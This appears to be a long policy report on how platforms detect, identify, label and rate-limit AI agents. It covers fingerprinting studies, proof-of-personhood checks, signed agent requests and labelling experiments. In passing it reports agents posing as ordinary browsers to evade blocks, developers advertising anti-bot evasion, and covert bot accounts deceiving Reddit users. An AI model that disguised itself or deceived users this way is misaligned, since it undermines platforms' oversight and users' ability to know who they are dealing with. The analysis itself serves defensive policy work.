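Two studies from 2026 tested real agents. Wang and colleagues built a website where visitors booked a flight, shopped and replied in a forum. They ran seven agents on it, about 1,000 times each: ChatGPT's agent, OpenAI's Atlas browser, Claude's Chrome extension, Perplexity's Comet, Manus, Browser Use and Skyvern. Fifty-six students did the same tasks in 546 sessions. The researchers trained a classifier on 80% of the data and had it label the rest as human or as one of the seven agents.

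Kang and colleagues sent six agents through seven web pages, 30 times each. Three were open-source (AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern), and the others came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Thirty people visited the same pages, and three traditional crawlers provided a further comparison.

The first study reports F1 scores, which combine the share of a group's members that the classifier finds with how often it is right when it assigns something to that group. A perfect score is 1.

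| Signals | Wang and colleagues (F1) | Kang and colleagues (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of requests | Not tested separately | 86% |
| Encryption and connection settings | Not tested | 77% |
| Headers | Not tested | 82% |
| Browser traits | 0.82 | Not tested |
| Typing, scrolling, mouse and similar behaviour | 0.999 | 100% |
| All of the study's signals together | 1.00 | 100% |

Many of the errors in the lower-scoring results confused one agent with another, which matters less to a platform that only wants to know whether a person is there. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, for example, had nearly identical connection settings and headers. A worse problem for such a platform is that timing alone was a poor way to recognise people, with an F1 of 0.54.

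The high scores from connection and browser traits partly reflect which computers the researchers used. To protect participants' privacy, Kang and colleagues had all 30 people browse on the researchers' laptop, so the classifier could have learned to recognise that laptop. When they removed the features most likely to identify a machine, the F1 score for detecting people from connection settings fell from 0.97 to 0.84. In Wang and colleagues' study, the students used their own computers while the local agents ran on the researchers' machines. Wang and colleagues concede that people and agents may share browser traits outside the laboratory. An agent working in its owner's everyday Chrome certainly will share them.

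Using behaviour avoids that difficulty, but behaviour depends on the task. When Wang and colleagues trained the classifier on two of their tasks and tested it on the third, the score from behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser traits brought it back to between 0.93 and 0.97, although the agents ran on the same kinds of machines as in training.

Neither study tested a classifier on an agent that was not in its training data. The *FP-Agent* classifier must put every visitor into one of eight groups, so it would label a new agent as a person or as one of the seven original agents. Wang and colleagues think some of the differences between people and agents may carry over to new agents. That is plausible, since software doesn't move a mouse by hand, but Kang and colleagues report that the Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents they tested did move the pointer between clicks.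 These were different products from the ones whose pointers had jumped.

New versions of agents pose the same problem. ChatGPT's agent changed some of its browser traits while Wang and colleagues were still measuring it, and Kang and colleagues expect their classifier to get worse as agents change. The agents in both studies were unmodified. Kang and colleagues argue that imitating a person on every signal at once would take a lot of resources, but they left testing this for later work.

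Ordinary defences did much worse than the researchers' classifiers. Wang and colleagues switched on the bot controls in Cloudflare's free service, and six of the seven agents still completed their tasks. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, which is in its directory of verified bots and probably gave itself away by identifying itself. Cloudflare's paid service may do better.

A platform also needs time to decide whether a user is an agent. The *FP-Agent* classifier's performance levelled off after about a minute of combined data, while Kang and colleagues reached an F1 of just over 0.6 after three requests. A social network can watch an account for weeks before acting, but a marketplace that wants to stop an agent from buying must decide by checkout.

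### Why most flags can be wrong

The false positive rate, the share of human accounts that a detector wrongly flags as automated, is the number that matters most to ordinary users. Neither study can estimate it precisely. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of people would make no mistakes in a test on 30 people about one time in five. Wang and colleagues tested on roughly 110 human sessions, where a detector with a 1% error rate would make no mistakes about one time in three. Their participants were also all undergraduates, and someone whose password manager fills in a form all at once may look more like an agent than any of those students did.

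Even a 1% error rate affects many people on a large platform. Suppose a platform has 100 million accounts and a detector that catches 90% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of the people. The share of flagged accounts that belong to people depends heavily on how common agents are.

| | Agents run 2% of accounts | Agents run 0.2% of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts run by agents | 2,000,000 | 200,000 |
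| Agents correctly flagged | 1,800,000 | 180,000 |
| People wrongly flagged | 980,000 | 998,000 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 35% | 85% |

In general, if agents run a share p of the accounts, and the detector flags a share t of the agents and f of the people, the share of flags that are right is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

The detector has the same error rates in both columns. But when agents are rare, people outnumber them so heavily that the detector wrongly flags more people than it catches agents. For nine flags in ten to be right in the second column, it could wrongly flag only about one person in 5,000. A test on 30 people, or on 110 sessions, is far too small to show an error rate that low.

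It is hard to know what share of accounts agents run. Meta estimates that about 3% of its accounts are fake, but that figure covers every kind of fake and would leave out a real person's account that an agent now runs. Removal counts don't settle the question either. X removed 42,000 chatbot accounts in July 2026 (The News International, *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users*, 2026) and posted updates on the campaign for 24 hours (Montti, *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time*, 2026), but that total doesn't show how many of the accounts belonged to people or how many agents X missed.

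A platform can require stronger evidence before its detector flags an account, which spares more people but misses more agents. It can also change what happens after a flag. Closing 980,000 people's accounts would be indefensible, but asking them to touch a fingerprint reader might be acceptable. If 95% of them did so successfully, 49,000 would still be wrongly treated as agents.

### Asking for proof of a person

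Reddit and X now both do something like this. Under its March 2026 policy, Reddit may require an account that shows signs of automation to confirm that a person is behind it, and may restrict the account if it fails, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). Slashdot reports that one sign is how fast the account writes or posts. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* adds that Reddit is starting with checks on the user's own device, including passkeys, login keys that the owner typically unlocks with a face, a fingerprint or a PIN.

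X introduced its "liveness check" in October 2026. X may ask for one when its systems flag an account for what it calls "unusual or automated-looking activity" (quoted in MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness*, 2026). The user can record a selfie video or use Apple's Face ID or Touch ID. Hutchinson (2026) writes in *X adds liveness check to counter bots* that X will soon also let people wave a hand at the camera, which he thinks could be less intrusive.

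Huffman has said that Face ID or Touch ID "actually just proves there's a person there or gets you pretty far" (Slashdot's *Reddit Is Weighing Identity Verification Methods To Combat Its Bot Problem*). "Gets you pretty far" is more accurate, because a face scan can't show who decides what an account posts. If X flagged the account that looks for conversations about personal finance and joins in, its operator could pass the scan and the agent could go back to replying to strangers. The Threads account in the 2024 test did much the same after its single phone check.

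The checks work better against someone with hundreds of accounts, who has to respond every time one of them is flagged. But Face ID only confirms to a website that the face matched the one stored on the phone. It doesn't identify the person, so one person could vouch for many accounts unless the platform limits how many a device may confirm. A selfie video gives the platform a face to compare, but Radivojevic and colleagues were already warning in 2024 that people could pass verification with AI-generated selfies.

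Proof of personhood, a credential meant to close this gap, shows that its holder is a human who has not already used it to open another account, without revealing a name. A company co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman issues one, World ID, after scanning a person's irises, and Slashdot lists it among the tools Reddit may use. If every Reddit account had required such a credential, the Zurich team would have had to find 34 people for its 34 accounts. Those people could still have handed their accounts to the software, and people can also lend or sell their credentials.

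A platform could repeat the check at unpredictable times. An account would then look suspicious if it posted day and night but its owner could complete the check only in the afternoon. MJ Rathbun's 59 hours of unbroken activity on GitHub might have stood out this way. But Reddit has promised that checks will be rare, and each extra check interrupts people who have done nothing wrong.

The methods also differ in how much they reveal to the platform about the user, from almost nothing with a passkey to the user's face with a selfie video. Huffman has promised to keep users' names from Reddit and their usernames from the companies that check them. Reddit likes government ID least, but age-verification laws may require it in Britain, Australia and some American states. Engadget's *Reddit is weighing identity verification methods to combat its bot problem* suggests that having to provide such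 personal data could be a dealbreaker for people who value Reddit's anonymity.

Slashdot's *Reddit Will Force Everyone to Log In* (2026) reports that Reddit plans to require an account even to browse, largely to curb unauthorised scraping and automated traffic. Reddit could then judge each visit against the account's history, but a person who only wanted to read about an illness would have to leave a record of doing so.

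### Wrongful bans and appeals

Most of what the public knows about wrongful bans comes from people who complain. AARP, an American organisation for older people, describes an Instagram user whose appeal Meta denied by email within minutes. Meta gives people 180 days to appeal a suspension, after which they can't get another review. PiunikaWeb found users on X who said denials arrived seconds after they appealed. The notices cited violations such as "indiscriminate following" without details of what the account had done.

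Some of the people who complained may really have been running bots, and complaints can't establish an error rate. Denials within seconds are still a bad sign. They can be correct, but no person can examine an account's history that quickly, so the same kind of software that flagged the account may be reviewing the appeal. A vague notice makes this worse, because a user who doesn't know what looked automated can't explain that they dictate their posts or use a screen reader.

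Human review would cost less than the size of these platforms suggests. In the first example, the detector flags 2.78 million accounts. If every owner appealed and each case took five minutes, the reviews would take about 232,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 116 people. A company with 100 million users can probably afford that, though a small forum could not pay for even a few reviewers. Five minutes won't always be enough, since the reviewer may have only the same ambiguous signals the software had. When the evidence stays ambiguous, the platform could limit the account's posting but keep its messages and contacts intact, so a mistake is easy to undo.

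Successful appeals also undercount the mistakes, because many people give up or never learn that they can appeal. A platform would get a better estimate by having staff investigate a random sample of all flagged accounts. If it published the result, outsiders could judge whether its detector is accurate enough to justify removing anyone.

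## Can outside agents be made to identify themselves?

Detectors miss some agents and wrongly flag some people, so platforms would benefit if honest agents could prove who they are. Such proof won't expose operators who want to deceive, but it lets platforms treat recognised agents differently from unknown traffic.

An identifier can show that a visitor is an agent, which developer runs it, or which person it acts for. Someone who gets a reply from a stranger on X mostly needs to know whether a machine wrote it. A marketplace strained by one company's shopping agents needs that company's name. Scott Shambaugh, whom an agent attacked in a blog post, needed to find the person behind it, which a "bot" label would not have helped him do.

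A platform can know that an agent is present without knowing whose it is, or know whose account is being used without knowing that an agent is using it. Reddit's [App] label shows readers only that an account is automated. When an agent works in its owner's logged-in browser, the platform knows whose account it is but may not know that an agent is there.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) call tying each action of an AI to a responsible human "thin" identification, much as banks must know their customers. "Thick" identification would also separate agents from one another as lasting actors with their own goals, so that the law could penalise the agent itself. Thick identification is much harder because agents can copy themselves, combine several companies' models and disappear. A platform needs only thin identification to suspend an account or help a victim find the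 operator.

### One signed request

Anyone can send a User-Agent string that contains "ChatGPT-User". An IP address is harder to fake, but a developer that rents cloud servers shares its addresses with other customers, and buying a dedicated block is expensive. Web Bot Auth uses a digital signature instead. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) explains how it works.

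1. Before any visit, the agent's developer generates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign. Anyone with the public key can check a signature but can't produce one.
2. The developer publishes the public key in a file at a fixed location on its own website. Each key has an ID computed from the key itself.
3. The agent prepares its request for the shoe page and signs parts of it with the private key. It must sign at least the marketplace's domain name (or the page's full address) and the address that leads to the developer's keys. The signature also covers the time it was created, the time it expires, the key's ID and a tag that marks it as Web Bot Auth.
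4. The marketplace reads the developer's address in the request and fetches the public key from there, unless it already has a recent copy. It uses an encrypted connection, which confirms that the key really came from that domain.
5. The marketplace rebuilds the signed text from the request it received and checks the signature against it. If anyone has changed a signed part on the way, the check fails. The marketplace also checks that the signature has not expired.

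The agent computes s = Sign(private key, m), where m is the signed text. The marketplace computes Verify(public key, m′, s), where m′ is the text it rebuilt. The check succeeds only if m′ is the same as m.

The marketplace then knows that someone with one of the developer's keys signed the request. It can allow, limit or block the developer by that web address, even if the agent moves to another server or the developer replaces its keys. If the marketplace can't fetch the key, it should treat the request as unverified rather than forged, because the developer's website may be down.

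The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has not yet made Web Bot Auth a standard. Its working group posted its first version of the draft on September 1, 2026, and intends it for the standards track. That version, by Meunier and Major, expires on March 5, 2027 unless a newer one replaces it. OpenAI already signs the requests that ChatGPT's agent makes.

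### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature doesn't show that an agent is harmless or that anyone authorised what it is doing. A fraudster can register a domain, publish a key there and sign every request correctly, then register another domain if a site blocks the first. Meunier and Major accept this, because they designed the system for honest agents that want sites to recognise them. But an honest developer's agent will also sign correctly after a hidden instruction has hijacked it.

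The signature may also cover less than a platform expects. If the agent signs only the minimum, anyone who obtains the request can attach its signature to a different request to the same site until the signature expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours, and the one in their example lasts about three hours.

This matters more for posting than for browsing. The text of a post usually travels in the body of a request, which the draft doesn't require agents to sign, partly because most automated requests only fetch pages. So a social network that kept the signature couldn't use it later to prove that the agent had sent those exact words. The network could fix this by requiring agents that post to also sign a digest of the body, a short code that changes whenever the text does.

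If someone steals the private key, the developer can remove the matching public key from its website but can't notify every site at once. Sites that have saved a copy of the public key may keep accepting the stolen key until they refresh that copy, which could take a day with the settings in the draft's example.

Meunier and Major emphasise that a missing signature is not evidence of anything. The visitor may be a person, an agent whose developer hasn't adopted the system, or an agent that is hiding. To find hidden agents, a platform still has to rely on fingerprinting and behaviour.

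The system also suits companies better than hobbyists. People who run OpenClaw on their own computers would each have to publish a key somewhere on the web. Every site the agent visited could recognise that key, and the sites could compare records to track its owner. Meunier and Major advise developers to use keys that represent a company or a role instead, but the key of an OpenClaw owner who acts only for themselves would still identify one person.

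### Proving a user's permission

Web Bot Auth deliberately leaves out delegation. In one of Meunier and Major's examples, Alice's agent opens a page through a remote browser, and both the agent and the browser sign the request. The site can tell that the browser passed on something the agent had signed, but not whether the agent authorised the browser to act for it, or whether Alice authorised anything. A related draft, which Pauly (2026) put to another IETF working group in February, includes token-based delegation among its ways of distributing keys.

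A delegation credential would record the user's permission and its limits. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, suggest building on OAuth, the standard behind the access tokens that X issues. They wrote this concept paper for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards body.

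The shoe purchase shows how such a credential could work. The owner logs in to the marketplace and approves one order of up to $150 before Friday. The marketplace issues a token that records the account, the agent's public key, the permitted actions and the expiry date. The agent attaches the token to its requests and signs them with its private key. Ordinary OAuth tokens work for anyone who holds them. Tying the token to the agent's key requires an extension to OAuth, which would prevent a thief who copied only the token from using it.

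The limits also protect the owner from the agent. If a hidden instruction causes the agent to order five pairs, the marketplace can refuse because the token permits only one order. The owner can cancel the token without changing a password.

A broad goal is much harder to put into a token. Booth and colleagues ask how to give an agent only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do. Someone who wants a following among cyclists could limit their agent to twenty posts a day, or to replying when someone mentions it, but permission to post would still allow personal attacks as well as helpful answers.

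If the platform issues the credential, users can send agents only with its approval, which supporters of a right of access want to avoid. If the developer issues it, the platform has to trust that the developer asked the user. Registration under Warner's AI AGENT Act would give platforms some basis for that trust.

Even a technically perfect authorisation token wouldn't settle who is liable for an agent's actions. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current protocols can show that an agent had technical authorisation, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted the authority. For example, if a teenager approved a shopping agent on a parent's logged-in laptop, the marketplace would issue the same token as if the parent had approved it.

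NIST's work so far will not help platforms much with outside agents. Its concept paper proposes to start with agents inside organisations, which can see and control both the agents and the systems they use. It leaves "external agents from untrusted sources", the kind that social networks and marketplaces have to deal with, for possible later work. The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, and NIST plans a demonstration project (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). In October, NIST also published Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), the second post in a series on agents' identity.

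### IDs for individual agents

A developer's signature doesn't distinguish one of its agents from another. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and co-authors proposed giving each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, its own ID. People dealing with an instance could use its ID to look up information, which might include whether the system had a safety certificate or whom to contact to shut it down. If the operator had registered the agent truthfully, Shambaugh could have used such an ID to report it to somebody able to stop it. Arbel and colleagues think proposals of this kind could solve the thin identity problem but not the thick one.

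Other proposals would have agents state their plans. A draft from the IETF (2026) describes a "Signature Agent Card", on which a developer would list an agent's identity, purpose, keys and expected rate of requests. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every request name the agent, the human it represents and what it intends to do. A platform could use the expected rate to set a limit and notice when an agent exceeds it. A stated purpose is less useful, because a signature proves who made the statement but not that it is true.

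Naming the human in every request would also stop people from reading anonymously through an agent. A person can now look up the symptoms of an illness without logging in, but their agent would have to give their name to do the same. Pattison and colleagues' idea of proving only that somebody authorised the agent would protect anonymity better, but Web Bot Auth can't do this yet because Meunier and Major left anonymous authentication out of the draft.

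### What agents do now

At the end of 2025, only one of the 30 agents indexed by Staufer and colleagues, ChatGPT's agent, signed its requests. Developers had published stable identifiers for only 7 of the agents, 6 presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers, and 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI.

Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and correspondence with developers, and did not test how the agents behaved, so some of the 21 may disclose themselves even though their developers haven't documented it. Developers gave substantive comments on only 4 of the 30 entries. The figures are also a year old, and developers may have changed their practice since.

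Some developers don't want sites to recognise their agents. Browser Use advertises that its agent gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human". Perplexity publishes the name of the program that fetches pages for its users, but Staufer and colleagues cite a Cloudflare investigation that found undeclared crawlers using generic browser strings to evade blocks.

### The cost of an honest name

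Developers have a practical reason to hide their agents. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, measured how websites respond when a program truthfully identifies itself as automated or falsely claims to be a well-known agent. They started with an October 2026 list of the 10,000 most popular web domains and got usable results from 4,705 sites after removing domains that didn't return a page to Chrome and merging duplicates.

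The researchers fetched each site's homepage and up to two other pages under 16 identities, including ordinary Chrome. The program, network and connection settings stayed the same, and in almost every case only the User-Agent string changed. They fetched every page as Chrome at the beginning and end of the sequence, and once at a random point in between. They counted a refusal only if the site had served the page to Chrome all three times, to avoid counting brief outages as refusals. Each site counted once, even if it refused on several pages.

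| Name the program gave | Sites that refused it |
|---|---|
| Chrome (the extra fetch) | 0.2% |
| Firefox | 0.5% |
| An unknown research bot | 5.7% |
| Claude-User | 17.7% |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% |
| Googlebot | 21.6% |
| GPTBot | 26.2% |

Every site that refused "ChatGPT-User" served the same program when it called itself Chrome. Nearly all the refusals recurred in a retest four to five days later. Refusals were less common among less popular sites and from a home connection, where 16% of a smaller sample of sites refused "ChatGPT-User".

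The 21% is the rate at which sites refused the researchers' program, which only claimed to be ChatGPT, and not the rate for the real ChatGPT. A site could see that the request hadn't come from one of OpenAI's published addresses. Because sites refused the false Googlebot about as often, and most of them presumably want Google to find them, many were probably refusing impostors.

A second test supports this. Chen and colleagues took 180 pages that had refused their false "Claude-User" and asked Anthropic's real fetcher to retrieve them. It retrieved 77%. It skipped another 14% because of robots.txt or another opt-out, and sites blocked only 2%. They did not run this test with OpenAI's fetcher, so the 77% shouldn't be compared with the 21% for ChatGPT.

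Sites could verify Anthropic's fetcher by its IP address. The fetcher also ran on different software from the researchers' program, which may have helped. Chen and colleagues conclude that signed requests would give the same advantage to developers who don't own IP addresses. That is plausible, but they didn't test signatures, and sites may still refuse signed requests from developers they don't recognize.

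An agent run by a small developer or an OpenClaw owner therefore currently loses access to some pages if it says it is an agent and can't prove more than that, when it could have loaded them by posing as Chrome. Posing doesn't always work, though. About a tenth of sites in a subsample refused programs that claimed to be Chrome but weren't full browsers.

A user whose agent is refused may suffer without knowing why. Chen and colleagues had six AI models answer questions from the block page a refused agent receives and, separately, from the page a browser receives. Depending on the model, the two sets of answers would have given a user materially different information on most or all of the 38 refused pages in the test. Sites that admit a declared agent occasionally show it different content from what they show browsers. One major news publisher gave programs with AI names a page containing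 a bank's sponsored text, but did not show that text to browsers or to the program calling itself Googlebot.

The study covered pages that anyone can read without an account. It doesn't show how often marketplaces refuse orders from declared agents, or how social networks treat those agents' posts.

### Publishing the rules

When agents fetching pages for users were refused, 88% of the refusals came from sites whose robots.txt did not exclude the agent. Chen and colleagues go too far in saying that no published policy states these refusals, because they don't report checking terms of service, where Amazon and eBay put most of their rules on agents. But a developer can hardly study thousands of contracts before its agent opens a page. An exclusion in robots.txt is also a poor sign that a site will refuse an agent, since 62% of the sites that excluded such an agent served it anyway.

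Site owners may not know which agents their sites refuse. Cloudflare and Akamai, two companies that stand between websites and their visitors, handled traffic for 49% of the sites but accounted for 75% of the refusals. Sites behind Cloudflare refused "ChatGPT-User" 27% of the time and the unknown bot 0.9% of the time, which suggests a rule that blocks particular names. An owner may have chosen that rule or just left a setting on.

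A platform should publish which agents it admits, for what purposes, and how they can prove their identity. Bandara and colleagues propose a machine-readable file for this, called agents.txt. When the platform turns an agent away, it should give a reason the agent can pass on to its user. Spammers would learn something from published rules, but a platform can explain how to gain entry without revealing how it detects agents that sneak in.

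The duty not to punish honesty is harder to define. A platform violates it when a developer proves its identity and its agent still fares worse than it would in disguise. Refusing an agent that calls itself "ChatGPT-User" without proof doesn't violate it, because the claim may be false. If a marketplace blocks every agent that identifies itself, developers' only reason not to hide is fear of a penalty. A better policy would give verified agents something that hidden ones lack, such as a higher rate limit or fewer CAPTCHAs. New developers could start with a low limit that rises if their agents behave well, so that verification doesn't become a privilege of large companies.

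The companies between platforms and agents need to publish their criteria too. Cloudflare employs Meunier, keeps a directory of verified bots, and since July 2025 has blocked AI crawlers by default while offering sites a way to charge them. It has good technical reasons to want reliable identification, but also a financial interest in which visitors get in free.

A platform can publish its rules and still refuse nearly all agents, as eBay does. An honest developer at least knows whether its agent is allowed, but if it obeys the rules, it may lose customers to a rival whose agent poses as a human shopper.

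## Do labels, rate limits and removals work?

When a platform knows or suspects that an agent runs an account, it can label the account, limit how often it can act, or remove it. Platforms often report how many accounts they have labelled or removed, but seldom whether their users were better off afterwards. Much of the evidence therefore comes from experiments and a simulation, and some of the argument is arithmetic.

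### Who carries a label

In May 2026 Instagram introduced a voluntary "AI creator" label for profiles. It said then that the label would not affect how its algorithm recommended an account's posts, according to MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label*. On August 31 it renamed the label "AI-generated profile" and told every account that features an AI-generated person to use it. Instagram no longer recommends accounts that it catches without the label, which makes it harder for them to find new followers and earn money. Android Central's *Is it AI?* explains that an owner can undo the penalty by adding the label.

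Instagram's labelling rule applies to accounts that present an invented person, whether a human or an agent runs them. Someone who writes every caption by hand for a computer-generated model needs the label, but an agent that joins strangers' conversations about personal finance doesn't, unless its profile shows an invented person. People who use AI tools but appear as themselves are also exempt, according to TechRepublic's *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real*. On December 2, Instagram extended the penalty to people who post realistic AI images and videos without labelling them. In *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, Hutchinson (2026) expects this to cause more false positives, and Instagram concedes that its systems "may not always get this right". The rule still doesn't cover plain text replies.

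Instagram does not appear to have published how many accounts have added the profile label, or how many have lost recommendations for leaving it off. A count of labels alone would not show how many are missing. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) reports more than 330 million labelled items on Instagram over 29 days in October 2024, but does not estimate how many items should have had a label. People saw those labels more than a trillion times and clicked or otherwise acted on them about 60 million times, or roughly once in 17,000 views, though many may have read a label without clicking on it.

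Independent researchers have measured how many AI-made posts carry labels, but not how many profiles do. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube and had experts examine 500 of them. The platforms had labelled only 33% of the posts that the experts identified as deepfakes. The researchers also uploaded material from ten popular AI tools, with the standard hidden marks that identify it as AI-made, and the platforms labelled 61% of it. The closest evidence on autonomous accounts comes from an August 2025 study, cited by Rijsbosch and colleagues, in which the research group AI Forensics examined what it called agentic accounts on TikTok. The account owners had labelled 30% of the posts and disclosed AI in the captions of another 12%, while TikTok had labelled 1%.

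Whether an owner labels an account voluntarily depends on what they would lose by doing so. Suppose an account gets 60% of its views from recommendations, and Instagram detects half of the accounts that break the rule and stops recommending them. An owner who doesn't add the label then loses 30% of the account's views on average, so labeling is better only if it would drive away fewer than that. The real figures are unknown. The owner can also wait until Instagram notices and then add the label. Because this restores recommendations, labeling the account from the start has little advantage over waiting. Instagram could fix this by restoring recommendations only after a delay.

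Snapchat gives owners even less reason to disclose that a video is AI-made. *Seven platforms just agreed on one rule* (Gupta, 2026) reports that since August 2026 Snapchat has refused to recommend fully AI-generated videos in Spotlight, its short-video feed. A creator who discloses that a video is entirely AI-made therefore loses as much reach as one who is caught hiding it.

### What a label does to the reader

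*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested a label on 1,500 British adults in July 2026. Each participant rated a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a bot that argued for it, and rated it again. One group got no disclosure. Another saw a prominent "AI-generated" card before the chat and a banner throughout. A third saw the same card with the bot's instructions added, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide that it was trying to persuade.

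| What participants saw | Average shift towards the bot's position |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the bot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The label made no practical difference, and the researchers could rule out an effect larger than 3.7 points either way. Almost everyone shown the label noticed it, but they learned nothing new from it, because 98–99% of participants in every group, including those who saw no label, knew they were talking to an AI. The instructions, which gave participants new information, halved the AI's effect on them.

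Rauchfleisch and Jungherr say that their results don't cover feeds, and people who get a reply on a social network often don't know that a machine wrote it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) comes closer to that situation, because some of its readers believed that a person had written what they read. The researchers showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as whether colleges should pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average, with no significant difference between the three groups.

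Labels have more effect on trust than on persuasion. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a survey experiment on a representative sample of British adults, found that people judged the same text less accurate when it carried an AI label, with limited effects on anything else. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on a chatbot that flatters its users. A basic AI label changed none of the perceptions measured. Warnings that the chatbot was sycophantic lowered trust in it slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, and had little effect on whether people followed its advice.

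People who disclose that they used AI can end up worse off than those who don't. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed their AI use became less trusted, even when disclosure was compulsory. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) summarises research which found that when only some items in a feed carry a warning, people find the others more believable. If the same holds for AI labels, a platform that labels a third of its deepfakes may be making the rest more convincing.

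Evidence about purchases is thinner. The same paper describes an experiment with Airbnb profiles, all written by people. Participants trusted a profile less when they thought AI had written it, but only if they believed the set mixed human and AI profiles. Such a mixture resembles a real marketplace, where buyers may suspect some listings and not others. But the experiment measured trust in hosts rather than bookings. It also has little bearing on shopping agents, whose disclosures go to the marketplace or the seller.

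*A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of symbolic awards given to Reddit users by accounts that appeared to be run by humans or bots. The awards didn't make users more active, and could make them less active when a bot explained that it had picked the winner by lottery. A visible bot can therefore discourage people, at least when its award means nothing, but Oda and colleagues caution that software that imitates conversation may have more influence than an award.

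None of these experiments tested the kind of lie that did most to make the Zurich accounts on Reddit objectionable. Readers can judge an argument about taxes by its reasons, but a claim to have survived a rape depends on there being a person behind the account, which an "automated" label directly contradicts. A label may also keep people from starting a conversation with a bot at all. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr couldn't measure this because their participants had to exchange at least two rounds of messages with the bot. For an account that joins conversations about personal finance to sell a course, "automated account promoting a paid course" would be a better label, since disclosing the purpose was what worked. Platforms would have to check such labels, because operators supply the information and may lie.

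### The arithmetic of rate limits

A common way to limit an account is the token bucket. The platform gives each account a store of up to b tokens, and every post, reply or like uses one. New tokens arrive at a rate of r per hour until the store is full, and an account with no tokens has to wait. In t hours an account can use the tokens it started with and those that arrive, so it can take at most

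b + rt

actions. The store lets people act in bursts, as they do when they answer a dozen messages after dinner, while r controls the long-run pace. With b = 20 and r = 10, the maximum is 20 + 10 × 24 = 260 actions in a day. Over a week it is 1,700, because the initial store counts only once.

Under this limit, the two accounts that published 4,999 posts on Moltbook in a minute could have published about 40. A limit meant to stop spam has to be much lower than the ones platforms set to protect their servers. X's example for developers, 900 requests in fifteen minutes, would allow 86,400 a day, far more than anyone wants to receive from one account.

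The limit fails when one operator has many accounts. With n accounts, the maximum rises to n(b + rt), so 1,000 accounts can take 260,000 actions a day without any of them breaking the rule. In August 2026 X said it had found a Chinese bot farm of 200,000 accounts, according to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*. At 260 actions a day each, those accounts could have taken 52 million actions a day.

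Lowering the limit for everyone doesn't solve this. To hold 1,000 accounts to a combined 260 actions a day, the platform would have to limit each account to about one action every four days, and ordinary people would leave. A low limit also doesn't catch a careful operator. The Zurich team's 34 accounts posted 1,783 comments over about four months, an average of one comment per account every two or three days.

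A limit binds only if it attaches to the operator. The platform could add a second bucket that all of an operator's accounts share, and let an action through only when both buckets have a token. Opening more accounts would then gain the operator nothing. The platform wouldn't need the operator's name, but it would need to know which accounts belong to the same one, and each way of finding out has a gap:

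- **The app.** X can count requests per app, which covers all the accounts that one app controls. An operator can register several apps, and an agent in a browser doesn't use one.
- **The developer's signature.** A limit on everything that OpenAI signs would put all of ChatGPT's users in one bucket, so a single spammer could use up everyone's allowance.
- **Shared connections.** A bucket for each internet address would make the students in a dormitory compete for tokens, while an operator with many addresses would escape.
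- **Proof of personhood.** A credential like World ID fits best, because each person can hold only one, but some people will refuse to get one and others will sell theirs.

A platform could combine these by setting low rate limits for accounts it can't link to anyone, and higher ones for accounts with a credential or a long record of good conduct. The low limits would also slow down new human users for a while, which is a real but modest drawback.

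Even a limit on each account makes spam more expensive, especially when the platform also removes accounts quickly. If an account costs c to set up and lasts T hours, its operator pays at least c / (b + rT) per action. Under the limit above, a $1 account that lasts ten days can take 2,420 actions, at about 0.04 cents each. If the platform removes it after one day, the cost rises to about 0.4 cents per action. That could make low-paid spam unprofitable, but it would make little difference to a fraudster who expects to take $5,000 from one victim.

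### What X's removals achieved

In July 2026, X removed 42,000 accounts that had used chatbots to automate replies. *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts and narrates the sweep live* (Fernandez, 2026) collects posts about the accounts by Nikita Bier, X's head of product. Bier objected to replies without "a human in the loop", not to AI-assisted writing. He said most of the accounts posted "thought-leadership slop" about AI to gain followers and attract paid promotion from AI companies. Some used xAI's Grok to do this. He also said that 99.99% of spam on X has an economic motive.

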